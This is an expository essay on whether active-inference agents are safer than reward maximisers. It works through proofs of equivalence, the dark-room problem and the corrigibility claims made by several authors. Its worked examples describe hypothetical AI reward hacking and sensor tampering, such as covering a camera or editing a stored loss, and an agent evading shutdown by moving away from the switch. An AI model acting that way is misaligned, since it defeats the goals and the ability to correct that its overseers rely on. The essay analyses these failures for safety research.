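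Predicting moral conduct is also different from engaging in it. A burglar may predict a householder's routine accurately without adopting any of it. Ratoff's conclusion follows only if the agent predicts that it will itself behave as humans do, and then acts to make that prediction true. A designer can build an agent to do this, but predicting other people accurately isn't enough to make an agent do it.

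### Predictions that cannot be revised

Ratoff's claim that the initial motives do not matter goes against a common view in philosophy, named after David Hume. On the Humean view, as Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe it in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, action requires both beliefs and desires, and desires do not reduce to beliefs. Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they do not match the world. Someone whose fridge is empty should give up the belief that it is full, but if they want it to be full, they should go shopping.

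Many supporters of predictive processing reject the division between beliefs and goals, since a theory with only predictions is simpler. This view would be attractive for safety because, if goals were just another kind of prediction, evidence might correct a bad goal as it corrects a false belief.

The philosopher Colin Klein raised a difficulty for this idea, which Junker and colleagues illustrate with a thirsty agent. The agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to survive contrary evidence. Otherwise, after a long day without water, the agent could conclude that it doesn't drink when it is thirsty. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it should give up the prediction. The prediction must therefore resist revision to cause action, but also be open to revision so that the agent can learn what is worth doing.

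The agent could have an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need exceptions for salt water, someone else's water and so on, and no creature is born with the full list. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs can adapt more easily, by keeping its beliefs about thirst and water and starting to want bottled drinks instead.

A theorist can keep evidence from revising a prediction much by giving the prediction very high precision. In the earlier cold room example, if the person predicts 21 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.01 and reads 17 on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule weights each figure by its precision, 10,000 for the prediction and 1 for the reading. The resulting estimate is 20.9996 degrees, so the person now believes that a cold room is warm. The 4-degree error between the prediction and the reading remains, and only a change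 in the reading can remove it, whether that comes from the fire or from the match.

Andy Clark responds to this kind of criticism by treating desires as predictions of what one would observe if one acted, with their precision determining how strongly they motivate. Junker and colleagues think the debate has overlooked a change in the theory. They distinguish an "optimistic" version, in which the agent acts because it expects good outcomes, from a "preference" version that appeared around 2015 along with expected free energy. The cleaning robot belongs to the preference version. It can be certain that the floor is dirty while C gives "clean" a probability of 0.95, so its belief differs from its preference. They conclude that this version is Humean and in this respect resembles reinforcement learning. In their view, a predictive processing theory that contains only predictions cannot explain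 all of agency.

The argument that evidence would correct an agent's goals depends on the version of prediction-error minimisation without separate preferences, which struggles to explain why the agent acts at all. An agent that ranks plans by expected free energy does have separate preferences. The philosopher David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences" applies to such an agent, so evidence could change its beliefs without correcting its goals.

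The same objection came up in an online exchange about whether prediction error could be the basis of human values and so give AI developers a precise target. The proposer described the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each sending a good signal when its prediction error is low and a bad one when it is high. Critics pointed out that many surprising things are good, such as children and creative work, and that solitary confinement is predictable but terrible. The proposer replied that evolution had fixed some of the brain's predictions, so that they update slowly or never.

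One commenter replied that a model is a prediction if people adjust it to fit reality, and an intention if they adjust reality to fit it. Control engineers call such an intention a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat, and the proposer readily adopted the term. But accepting it gives up most of what made the proposal interesting. An animal's set point for sugar evolved because eating sugar helped its ancestors to reproduce, and it does not depend on how often the animal actually gets sugar. Knowing that the animal minimises the error does not reveal where the set point is, so a developer who wanted to give an AI human values would still have to find all of those values.

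Another critic in the exchange argued that predicting something and wanting it affect planning differently. Someone who predicts a promotion may start spending the money, while someone who wants one thinks about the ways it might not happen and tries to prevent them. The same critic warned that observers could mistake many kinds of agent for ones that seek predictability, because almost any competent agent repeats what works once it has learned its surroundings, whatever its goals. Even a person who loves variety may rotate among a few favourite meals.

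### Learning what other people want

If predicting people does not make an agent share their goals, a designer could tell it to find out what they want and act on that. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Friston, propose this in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024). They start from the idea that an agent's model of the world contains its preferences, because the agent acts to make the model come true. If people also work this way, an agent that learned someone's world model would learn their preferences too. The designer would then require the agent to fulfil those preferences. To illustrate, they sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others.

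Much of the work is in learning the world model, a problem called structure learning. The agent has to discover which hidden variables exist, which of them cause which, and how strongly, as well as the current state of the world. It scores each possible model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, so a model with an additional variable scores higher only if that variable improves the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty.

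A model that fits a person's behaviour well may still not separate what they believe from what they want. A tenant who walks past a coffee stain may like clean floors and think this one is clean, or may have seen the stain and not care. Both explanations fit what the tenant did, but only in the first would the tenant be grateful for some cleaning. The agent could learn more by watching what the tenant does after someone points out the stain. Even then, it has to make assumptions about how people's beliefs and preferences lead to actions, and simple assumptions fail for people who are tired, forgetful or addicted.

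The plan also does not depend on minimising prediction error. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and faces the same ambiguity.

For the plan to work, the designer must also give the agent a rule to fulfil the preferences it infers, and the agent can satisfy this rule in unwelcome ways. If the tenant's preferences are about what they see, the agent can put a rug over the stain. It could also persuade the tenant to stop caring about stains, which matches preferences to outcomes as well as cleaning does. Both resemble sensor tampering, except that the agent alters someone else's input instead of its own.

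Da Costa and colleagues call their roadmap high-level and conceptual, and treat choosing the right generative model as an open problem. They cite a working system that uses models of this kind to learn arcade games within 10,000 steps. This result is evidence that agents can quickly learn the structure of small worlds, but no one in those games has preferences for the agent to discover.

### Caution from avoiding surprise

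Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes the broadest case for safety. He argues that an agent that minimises surprise has a kind of "natural" risk aversion, because it tries to keep its model of the world stable and predictable and acts to resolve unexpected observations. He contrasts this with reward maximisers, which may hack their rewards or explore in unsafe ways.

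For an agent that chooses between plans, the surprise that matters is measured against its preferences, so its caution depends on them. Suppose scrubbing always cleans the floor but has a one in ten chance of breaking a vase, and that the camera now sees everything perfectly. The designer gives an undamaged room with a clean floor a preferred probability of 0.9, a dirty floor 0.099 and a broken vase 0.001. Because there is no ambiguity, the expected free energy is just the risk:

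$$G(\text{scrub}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.46, \qquad G(\text{wait}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.099} \approx 2.31.$$

The robot scrubs despite the danger to the vase, even though the designer rated a broken vase as about a hundred times less acceptable than a dirty floor. If the designer lowers the figure for the vase to one in a trillion and raises the figure for a dirty floor to 0.1, scrubbing scores 2.53 and waiting 2.30, so the robot chooses the lower score and waits. The designer has to make the vase's figure extremely small to get the caution that most people would want. If the designer forgets about the vase and the camera only sees the floor, the robot has no reason to be careful with the vase. A reward maximiser has the same weakness, and its designer would likewise have to set a large enough penalty for the right accident.

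Wen also counts curiosity as an advantage, since an agent that seeks expected information gain explores in a more directed way than one that just seeks novelty. But curiosity works against caution, as when a robot finds an unlabelled switch that is equally likely to do one of two things, with a visible result. Pressing it offers an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The robot will press it if the expected loss under its preferences is smaller than that, so it may press unlabelled switches in a building where nobody should touch them.

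Resolving unexpected observations is not always safe. When a smoke alarm goes off unexpectedly, an agent can look for a fire or disconnect the alarm. Information gain favours looking, at least while the agent is unsure whether there is a fire. Once it is sure, its response to the noise depends on whether it prefers a building without fires or one without alarms.

### Openness to correction

According to Wen, the drive to minimise surprise also promotes corrigibility, which means letting people correct an agent or switch it off. This claim has some merit for correcting beliefs. If an operator tells the robot that the kitchen floor is dirty, and the robot models the operator as reliable, it will revise its belief and go to look.

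Correcting the robot's preferences is harder. When the operator says "stop cleaning", the robot may learn that the operator is annoyed, but this observation doesn't change its preferences, C. Switching the robot off raises the same problem. If an operator reaches for the switch while there is coffee on the floor, and the robot expects the floor to stay dirty afterwards, it will give being switched off the same score as waiting, 2.70. Getting out of the way and scrubbing gets a better score, 0.57. The simple robot can't make this comparison because its model doesn't include the operator, the switch or a way to escape, but a more capable agent would probably have a model that does.

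A designer could add a preference for obeying the operator, and if it were strong enough, the robot would stop. The robot would then be corrigible because the designer had chosen that preference, and a designer could likewise add a reward for obedience to a reward maximiser.

Uncertainty gives active inference a more promising route to safety. Wen mentions Millidge's suggestion that its Bayesian treatment of decisions may help developers see how well-calibrated uncertainty could protect against badly specified goals. An agent that was unsure which preferences it ought to have could treat the instruction "stop cleaning" as evidence about them. For this to work, the designer has to let the agent be uncertain about its preferences and specify how human instructions bear on them. Even then, the agent will defer only as long as it thinks the operator may know something it does not.

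Unlike Wen, Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference and AI alignment, worries that active-inference agents may not be corrigible even in principle. In his account, such agents hold beliefs of varying strength, including beliefs about what kind of agent they are, and act to fulfil them. A sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the free energy principle, or read about it, and come to believe that it is an active-inference agent. It might then disregard anything people tried to impose on it, because such impositions would contradict that belief.

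The last step is doubtful. An agent with a strong preference for following instructions minimises its free energy by following them, so learning that it minimises free energy gives it no reason to stop. Leventov's worry is more plausible when the agent's belief about itself is specific. An agent with a fixed prediction that it is the one who keeps the building clean will treat being retired as an error to remove, for the same reason that the thirsty agent keeps looking for water. A prediction firm enough to act as a goal is also hard for people to change with evidence. Leventov doesn't offer this as a reason to prefer reward maximisers, since he expects sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learners to end up behaving like active-inference agents.

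### Preferences in plain language

Despite his safety claims, Wen sees problems with the usual form of active inference. He says that in a complex environment the matrices A, B, C and D are hard to design and do not scale, and that the numbers in C are no easier to understand than the weights of a neural network. He proposes writing all four in ordinary language and having a large language model reason with them. A preference for the simplest solution that passes every test, for example, could be written as a sentence. People could then read and change the agent's beliefs and preferences. Many such agents would form a hierarchy in which higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top.

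Wen supports the use of language by comparing how monkeys and humans learn the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a player must work out the current rule for sorting a set of cards. Monkeys need about a year of conditioning to master it, whereas humans can learn it from a short explanation. He likens reinforcement learning to training the monkey, and hopes that language would let people instruct an AI directly.

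Writing the preferences as sentences would help supervisors catch some mistakes. A supervisor who read "keep the camera image free of dirt" might notice that it should say "floor". But a language model, which Wen's design uses as the agent's stable store of knowledge, has to interpret the sentence, and its workings are as opaque as those of the systems he criticises. Two models could interpret "keep the floor clean" differently, so that only one allows covering a stain with a rug, and the supervisor would find out only from what they did.

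Wen does check the model's reasoning by having it put two equivalent formulas for variational free energy into words and repeat its analysis until the two interpretations agree. This could catch careless reasoning, but the formulas are equal for any belief, including a wrong one, so agreement is no evidence that the model has understood the room or the instructions. The check is even weaker for expected free energy, because the formulas in use are not all interchangeable, as Champion and colleagues showed.

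These are proposals, and Wen ends with a plan to test the safety properties on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are suitable for testing whether people can follow the agent's stated beliefs, but less suitable for testing corrigibility. For that, an experimenter would have to add an operator whom the agent could benefit from ignoring, because a standard puzzle doesn't contain one.

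### Whether a simulated agent can have motives

All the proposals so far assume that only the agent's objective and model matter. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that what the agent is made of matters too. Kiefer is not hostile to active inference. He is affiliated with VERSES, a company that develops it, and he accepts that free energy is the cost function of living agents.

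His argument starts from motivation in living things. He thinks that it consists mainly of maximising entropy under constraints, where the constraints play a part similar to reward. One way to make this precise is an objective called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine where it ends up:

$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S\mid A).$$

Here $S$ is the resulting state, $A$ is the action and $H$ is entropy. An agent in a hallway that can reliably reach any of four rooms has a maximum empowerment of ln 4, or about 1.39, and an agent locked in a cupboard has none. The agent is better off with many possible futures, provided it can choose among them. Kiefer points out that a version of the active-inference objective can be seen as empowerment with preferred states as an added constraint.

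Kiefer then argues that writing down such an objective is not enough. In a living thing, coherent behaviour arises from random physical fluctuations at smaller scales, so its thinking and its physics are inseparable. A digital computer works by suppressing these fluctuations and forcing its transistors into definite states, and large disturbances at that scale would destroy the program. Even a program that simulates an active-inference agent therefore depends on keeping physical variability out. Kiefer concludes that such a program has no motivation of its own, only a cost function imposed from outside, and that reward hacking should be expected because it is just the system finding a way to minimise the function it was given.

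If he is right, replacing reward with prediction error would not prevent the problem in an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. His example is a powerful next-token predictor that takes its own earlier outputs into account. It might learn to seize resources so that it received only easily predicted inputs, or to edit the memory that stores its loss. In a footnote, he wryly calls this "active inference".

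The example is more convincing than the diagnosis, because living motivation does not seem to prevent this behaviour. People are alive in every sense that Kiefer requires, yet some take heroin, which produces the brain's signals of reward without the things those signals evolved to track. He could reply that addiction is an exception among creatures that mostly care about the world, whereas a simulated agent cares about nothing. He would then need to explain how physical variability helps a creature care about the floor rather than its image of the floor. Suppose an engineer replaced the robot's random-number generator with real thermal noise. The robot would choose each plan with the same probability as before, so it would be just as likely to cover the camera. Kiefer would say that a noise source attached to a digital program is not what he means, since the rest of the robot would still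 work by keeping noise out. The comparison would then have to be with machines in which the physics does the computing, and he mentions early attempts to build such hardware.

Kiefer also argues that if digital systems lack real motives, they are less likely to become the scheming agents that some people fear, and that making them larger would not change this. This is only partly reassuring, because in his own example a system could seize resources to make its inputs predictable without wanting anything in his sense. He accepts that AI with real motives might be self-interested, but thinks people could at least try to teach it values, as they teach one another through culture and education.

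## Proofs about when the two objectives coincide

An agent's choices depend on its model and its objective, whatever the agent is made of. One can therefore ask mathematically when an agent with prior preferences would act exactly like a reward maximiser.

### Turning a reward into a preference

A designer can convert any reward into preferences with one formula:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)/\tau}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')/\tau}}.$$

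Here $r(o)$ is the reward for outcome $o$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the preferences favour high rewards. Suppose the reward for outcome A is 1.39 higher than for outcome B. At a temperature of 1, A has a preferred probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06. A reward maximiser has no such setting, because doubling every reward leaves its choices unchanged.

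Taking logarithms inverts the formula to give $r(o) = \tau \ln P(o)$ plus a constant, so any preferences that give every outcome a nonzero probability are equivalent to a reward. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that active inference needs no explicit reward function, but the logarithm of the preferences gives an implicit one.

Converting a reward into preferences preserves any mistakes in it. In Van Roy's example, the designer gave an agent a reward of 1 per step for standing on a stepping stone, when the true value was −1. Over a hundred steps, standing there earns 100, while a trip to the goal earns about 21. If the designer converts these totals into preferences over whole paths at a temperature of 1, standing still becomes $e^{79}$ times as probable as the trip. When the result of every plan is certain and the agent can see it, a plan's expected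 free energy is minus its reward divided by the temperature, plus a constant. The agent then ranks plans as a reward maximiser would, at any temperature, so it stays on the stepping stone.

*Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, 2021) describes a simpler conversion that works for any task with a reward. The designer treats the reward as something the agent observes and makes the maximum reward the preferred observation. But if the agent can tamper with its reward input, it can satisfy this preference completely without doing the task.

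### The complete class theorem

Millidge relies on the complete class theorem to argue against Ratoff's claim that predictive agents would come to share human morals. The theorem is a result in decision theory that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. According to the theorem, if a decision rule cannot be improved in one situation without doing worse in another, then under suitable conditions it is the best rule for a Bayesian agent with some prior.

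Priors and goals are linked because a Bayesian agent multiplies probabilities by utilities, so its choices depend only on the products. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.3, loses 10 if they get wet, and loses 1 if they carry an umbrella on a dry day. Their expected losses are 3 for leaving the umbrella at home and 0.7 for taking it. A second person gives rain a probability of 0.6 but loses only 5 from getting wet and 1.75 from carrying the umbrella needlessly. Their expected losses are also 3 and 0.7. If both hear the same forecast and agree on how reliable it is, they will make the same choice, whatever the forecast. An observer could not tell from their choices which of them expects more rain and which minds getting wet more.

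*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* concludes that a prior and a utility function are two equivalent ways of stating a goal. If so, an agent whose goals take the form of priors can have any goal that a reward maximiser can. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, so Millidge also needs a way to find it. The exponential formula provides one for goals about outcomes.

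### Reinforcement learning as inference

Reinforcement learning also has a Bayesian form, called control as inference. Researchers add an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether a step was optimal, and set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step. (They can first subtract a constant from all the rewards so that none is above zero, which keeps the probability from exceeding 1.) The agent then assumes the answer is "yes" and infers which action it took.

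Suppose scrubbing earns 0 and waiting earns −1.39, so that "yes" has a probability of 1 for scrubbing and 0.25 for waiting. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives scrubbing a probability of 0.8 and waiting 0.2, given a "yes". Maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the action gives the same probabilities. Always scrubbing and tossing a coin both score 0 on that measure, while scrubbing 80% of the time scores 0.22, the highest possible. Dividing the rewards by a lower temperature brings the answer closer to always scrubbing, which is what ordinary reward maximisation would choose.

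Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the two frameworks term by term. Both start with a model of the world that contains no goals, and they differ mainly in where they add them. Control as inference leaves the model accurate and adds the optimality variable. Active inference, in the version they analysed, biases the model itself so that it predicts preferred observations. When they moved this bias from the prior to the likelihood, meaning the probability of each observation given the state, they got exactly the objective that control as inference uses when the agent can see the state directly. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) started from optimal control under partial observation and derived a formulation equivalent to active inference.

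Where the goals are placed does affect exploration. Control as inference explores by making actions more random, whereas active inference has a term for expected information gain. According to Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), control as inference is active inference with the free energy of the future in place of expected free energy. Schneider is more sceptical about the information term, arguing that it comes from an assumption that rarely holds. In a small test environment, he found that only agents that made this assumption sought information. None of this affects which outcomes the designer can make the agent pursue.

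### The equivalence theorem

The most precise statement of when the two kinds of agent agree comes from Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Friston was one of the authors. They consider a world with finitely many states, actions and time steps, and an agent that already knows how its actions change the world and how much reward each state earns. They turn the reward into preferences over states with the exponential formula. If the agent can see the state, the expected free energy of a plan is then

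$$G = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \;-\; H[\text{future states}] \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

As the temperature falls towards zero, the reward term grows without bound, while the entropy term stays the same size. In the limit, any plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans maximise expected reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

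The agents can agree even when the temperature isn't extremely low. Suppose an agent makes one move, which takes it to one of four rooms, and the best move leads the others by 0.1 in expected reward. The entropies of two moves can differ by at most ln 4, or about 1.39, so the agent will choose the best move at any temperature below about 0.07.

Agreement is harder to achieve over several steps. The standard for comparison is Bellman optimality. A policy, or way of choosing actions, is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a policy by working out the best final move in every situation, then the best move before that, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a trip to the grocery store, in which the planner starts with the goal of being there, then considers the drive,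 and finally decides to put on their shoes.

The standard form of active inference is provably Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but not in general beyond that, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a robot can take a side door for a certain reward of 0.8, or a main door that leads with equal probability to a red room or a blue room. In either room it earns 1 for pressing the button of the same colour. Any fixed sequence through the main door, such as "main door, then red button", earns only 0.5 on average, so the standard agent takes the side door. An agent that planned to choose the button after seeing the room would take the main door and earn 1.

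A newer form called sophisticated inference does plan in this way, scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, given what it finds. Da Costa and colleagues proved that in the zero-temperature limit this coincides with backward induction, and is therefore Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. The results extend to an agent that cannot see the state, if it infers the state exactly. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published scheme for sophisticated inference generally uses approximations, so in practice the reward it obtains depends on how accurate those approximations are. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that is still learning how the world works or what earns reward.

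The theorem about whether active inference can maximise reward also has a consequence for reward hacking. If the plan with the highest reward is a hack, and the agent's model includes that plan, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions will choose it. The tie-breaking rule does not prevent this, because it depends on how uncertain the futures are, not on whether the designer would approve of them. An active-inference agent will share more of an ideal reward maximiser's hacks the more closely it matches that maximiser's performance.

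The two agents can differ when the temperature is higher, when several plans earn the maximum reward, or when some states give ambiguous observations. The conversion can also produce preferences over observations that break the limit Champion and colleagues found. For the cleaning robot's camera at a temperature of 1, this happens when the rewards for the two readings differ by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by attaching the reward to states.

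### Evidence and divergence objectives

At higher temperatures, a preference can mean either of two things. If an agent's preferences are 80% A and 20% B, it might treat A as the better outcome and try to get it every time, or it might try to bring about A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the first an evidence objective and the second a divergence objective. With $q$ for the agent's predictions under a plan and $P$ for its preferences, they are

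$$\text{evidence: maximise } \mathbb{E}_{q(o)}[\ln P(o)], \qquad \text{divergence: minimise } D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\,].$$

Suppose the agent sees A and B without error and has two actions. One always gives A, and the other gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time.

| | A for certain | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (higher is better) | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| Divergence (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0 |
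| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.50 |

The evidence objective favours getting A for certain, which scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, because the lottery's average also includes the much lower ln 0.2. The divergence objective favours the lottery, because it matches the preferences perfectly. The evidence equals minus the divergence minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ only by the entropy in the last row.

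A reward maximiser with a reward of 1.39 for A and 0 for B would choose the certain action, as would an agent using the evidence objective, because the expected reward is 1.39 for that action and 1.11 for the lottery. An active-inference agent would choose the lottery, because there is no ambiguity here and its expected free energy is therefore just the divergence. If the preferences are sharper, with a preferred probability for A above about 0.924, both objectives favour the certain action. For the same rewards, this corresponds to any temperature below about 0.55.

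Millidge and colleagues also tested the two objectives numerically on a desired distribution with two humps, centred on 1 and 4. The agent could adjust the means and variances of its predicted distribution. Under the evidence objective, it put nearly all its probability in a very narrow spike at the desired distribution's highest point. Under the divergence objective, it reproduced both humps almost exactly.

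They suggest that divergence objectives could explain probability matching, which psychologists have observed in people who choose repeatedly between two options. If one option pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the better one about 90% of the time instead of always. They then win 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) instead of 90%. But if people's preferences are about how often they win, a divergence objective produces matching only for someone who wants to win 82% of the time. Someone who wanted to win 95% of the time would always choose the better option.

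Millidge and colleagues point out that KL control, an existing reinforcement learning method, uses a divergence objective, as active inference does. However, researchers have applied KL control only where the agent can observe the state.

### Whether matching curbs extreme behaviour

In *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022), Millidge argues that, to make agents safer, designers should convert a reward into a desired distribution and have the agent match it, because the outcome that maximises an imperfect reward is likely to exploit a flaw in it. A matching agent would spread its probability over the many outcomes that are good enough. He adds that many disaster scenarios, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very low entropy, so an agent that kept its future varied would tend to avoid them.

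Suppose there are 1,000 good outcomes with a reward of 5 each, and one exploit with a reward of 10. A reward maximiser chooses the exploit every time. At a temperature of 1, the desired distribution gives the exploit a probability of $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 1000\,e^{5})$, or about 13%. That is a large improvement, but an exploit in one out of eight cases could still be a disaster. If the exploit earns 15, its probability rises to 96%. Matching therefore helps when the good outcomes are numerous and the flaw in the reward is small, but the number of good outcomes needed grows exponentially with the size of the flaw.

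The agent also needs a way to produce the spread. If each plan leads to one certain outcome and the agent takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy $G$, it will choose the exploit, just as a maximiser does. If it instead draws plans at random with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, it will choose the exploit 13% of the time. The protection here comes from the random draw, so making the agent always take its best plan would remove that protection.

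Matching can introduce errors because the conversion depends on how the designer counts outcomes. Suppose a whole vase is one state with a reward of 5, and a broken vase is 500 states with a reward of 0 each, one for every arrangement of the pieces. At a temperature of 1, the broken states together get a preferred probability of 77%. If smashing the vase makes all 500 arrangements equally likely, its divergence from the preferred distribution is 0.26, compared with 1.47 for leaving the vase alone. An agent that minimises divergence will therefore smash the vase, while a reward maximiser would leave it alone however the designer counted the pieces.

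Even a sensible preference distribution helps only if it is over the right variables. The cleaning robot's preferences, 95% "clean" and 5% "dirty", are over camera readings rather than the floor itself. Showing the camera a recording in which the floor is clean in 19 out of 20 frames would therefore give a divergence of 0, compared with 0.244 for scrubbing the coffee.

Developers of language models have met the problem of extreme optimisation in practice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward alone makes a model's output distribution collapse, so that its outputs lose their variety. The usual remedy is to penalise the KL divergence from the original model. They interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are desirable. In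 an online discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader asked whether safety researchers should put most of their effort into getting guarantees about the target distribution. If the target is wrong, an agent that matches it more accurately will also reproduce its errors more accurately.

### What the wider framework is worth

Supporters of active inference accept much of this mathematics but draw a different conclusion. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treat reward maximisation as a special case in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, because removing the information term from expected free energy leaves expected utility. They derive expected free energy from physical assumptions about large-scale agents, chiefly that an agent responds deterministically to its environment. They then argue that any reinforcement-learning agent that satisfies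 these assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some model of the world and some preferences.

They claim that designers do not need to add separate bonuses for exploration, and can explain an agent's behaviour by looking at the goals and assumptions in its model. Da Costa and colleagues add that the agent avoids risk, which would be useful in applications such as robot-assisted surgery. They acknowledge that avoiding ambiguity can also bias the agent, like a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

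The universality claim does not support the argument that active inference avoids reward hacking. If every suitable reinforcement learner has an equivalent active-inference agent, then so does every suitable reinforcement learner that hacks its reward. Explainability is a better argument, because a designer who writes the model by hand can inspect it for preferences that a hack would satisfy. This advantage is much weaker when a large neural network learns the model. It does not apply to a reinforcement learner that has merely been redescribed as an active-inference agent, because its model and preferences are only implicit in its behaviour.

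Millidge, who proved several of these results, judged active inference less favourably in 2024. He had begun his doctorate hoping that it would improve on reinforcement learning. When he scaled it up with deep neural networks, however, its results were similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He came to see the two as essentially the same, with a technical difference in how they encode reward. He agrees that reinforcement learning could be called a subset of active inference, but he thinks this makes little practical difference, because researchers can move algorithms freely between the two, and anyone who wants an agent to seek information can simply add a bonus for it.

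The dispute is therefore mostly about usefulness. Da Costa and colleagues value a framework that makes assumptions explicit, while Millidge looks for better performance and does not find it. He still sees promise for AI safety in agents that are uncertain about their goals, the idea Wen took up. Suppose an agent thinks an exploit is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and knows that an ordinary outcome is worth 5. The exploit has an expected value of 0, so the agent will choose the ordinary outcome. But a reward maximiser with the same uncertainty would make the same choice, so this protection does not require replacing reward with prediction error.

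## Formal analysis of agents that can alter their own inputs

The equivalence proofs treat the agent's sensors as given, but a real agent can often choose what its sensors pick up, either by moving to a place where nothing happens or by interfering with the sensors. Philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly discussed the first possibility, which they call the dark-room problem, while computer scientists have analysed the second.

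### Why a predictor would leave a dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) takes the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, points out that surprise depends on how an agent interprets what it sees. He imagines going to a football match and finding all the players running round the edge of the pitch. He could stop being surprised by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting. But if an agent can adopt any interpretation, whatever it does will count as reducing surprise, and the theory that agents minimise surprise is true by definition. If it has no interpretation and only counts how often each sensation occurs, it should go to the nearest dark room and stay there.

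Friston replies that this confuses the entropy of the sensations, which measures how much they vary, with their average surprise under the agent's model. Suppose the model gives a dark hour a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among ten ordinary scenes. In a dark room the sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each hour has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If the agent instead moves evenly among the ten scenes, the entropy rises to 2.30 but the surprise falls to 2.31 an hour, so it should leave the dark room. Friston adds that some animals live in caves because evolution has fitted their models to that life.

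The reply works only while the agent keeps expecting a varied life. Suppose its initial expectations carry as much weight as 100 hours of experience, and it learns by counting. After nine hours in the dark, it will give darkness a higher probability than any of the ordinary scenes, and the dark room will be the least surprising place to stay. Friston points out that evolution also shapes an animal's model, over far longer than one lifetime. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, so its designer would have to fix the expectation by hand.

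Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) describes the dark room as a way to "hack" prediction-error minimisation. They argue that hunger would not drive the agent out, because it predictably worsens until the agent dies. They also doubt that an agent leaves because it predicts that it does not linger in dark rooms. People don't seem to make such predictions, and a theorist who can add them freely can explain any behaviour. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, to which Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcing", used this way, explains nothing.

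Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, defend the view that an agent's predictions are systematically biased towards good outcomes. A starving animal still predicts adequate glucose and looks for food to make the prediction true. Whether a prediction works as a goal or as a belief depends on how firmly the agent holds it. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may work hard to live up to that view, but she will revise it if she keeps doing badly. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that the theory is testable because, once a theorist has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, the organism's behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

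Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants. A feast with friends is a good outcome for most people but not for an ascetic. They argue that appealing to optimism therefore reintroduces the desires that the theory was supposed to do without. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the right temperature. Hardly anyone would want to stay there, even though all the body's predictions would come true.

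Pessimistic predictions cause a different problem. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If agents acted only to fulfil their predictions, this person would drink more. An agent whose preferences are separate from its predictions avoids the problem, because it can predict an accident without trying to cause one.

### Curiosity as a way out

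*The Problems with Prediction* separates the question of why agents don't avoid all stimulation from that of why they play and explore. Optimistic predictions are a better answer to the first question than to the second, because an agent can satisfy its bodily needs without being curious about anything.

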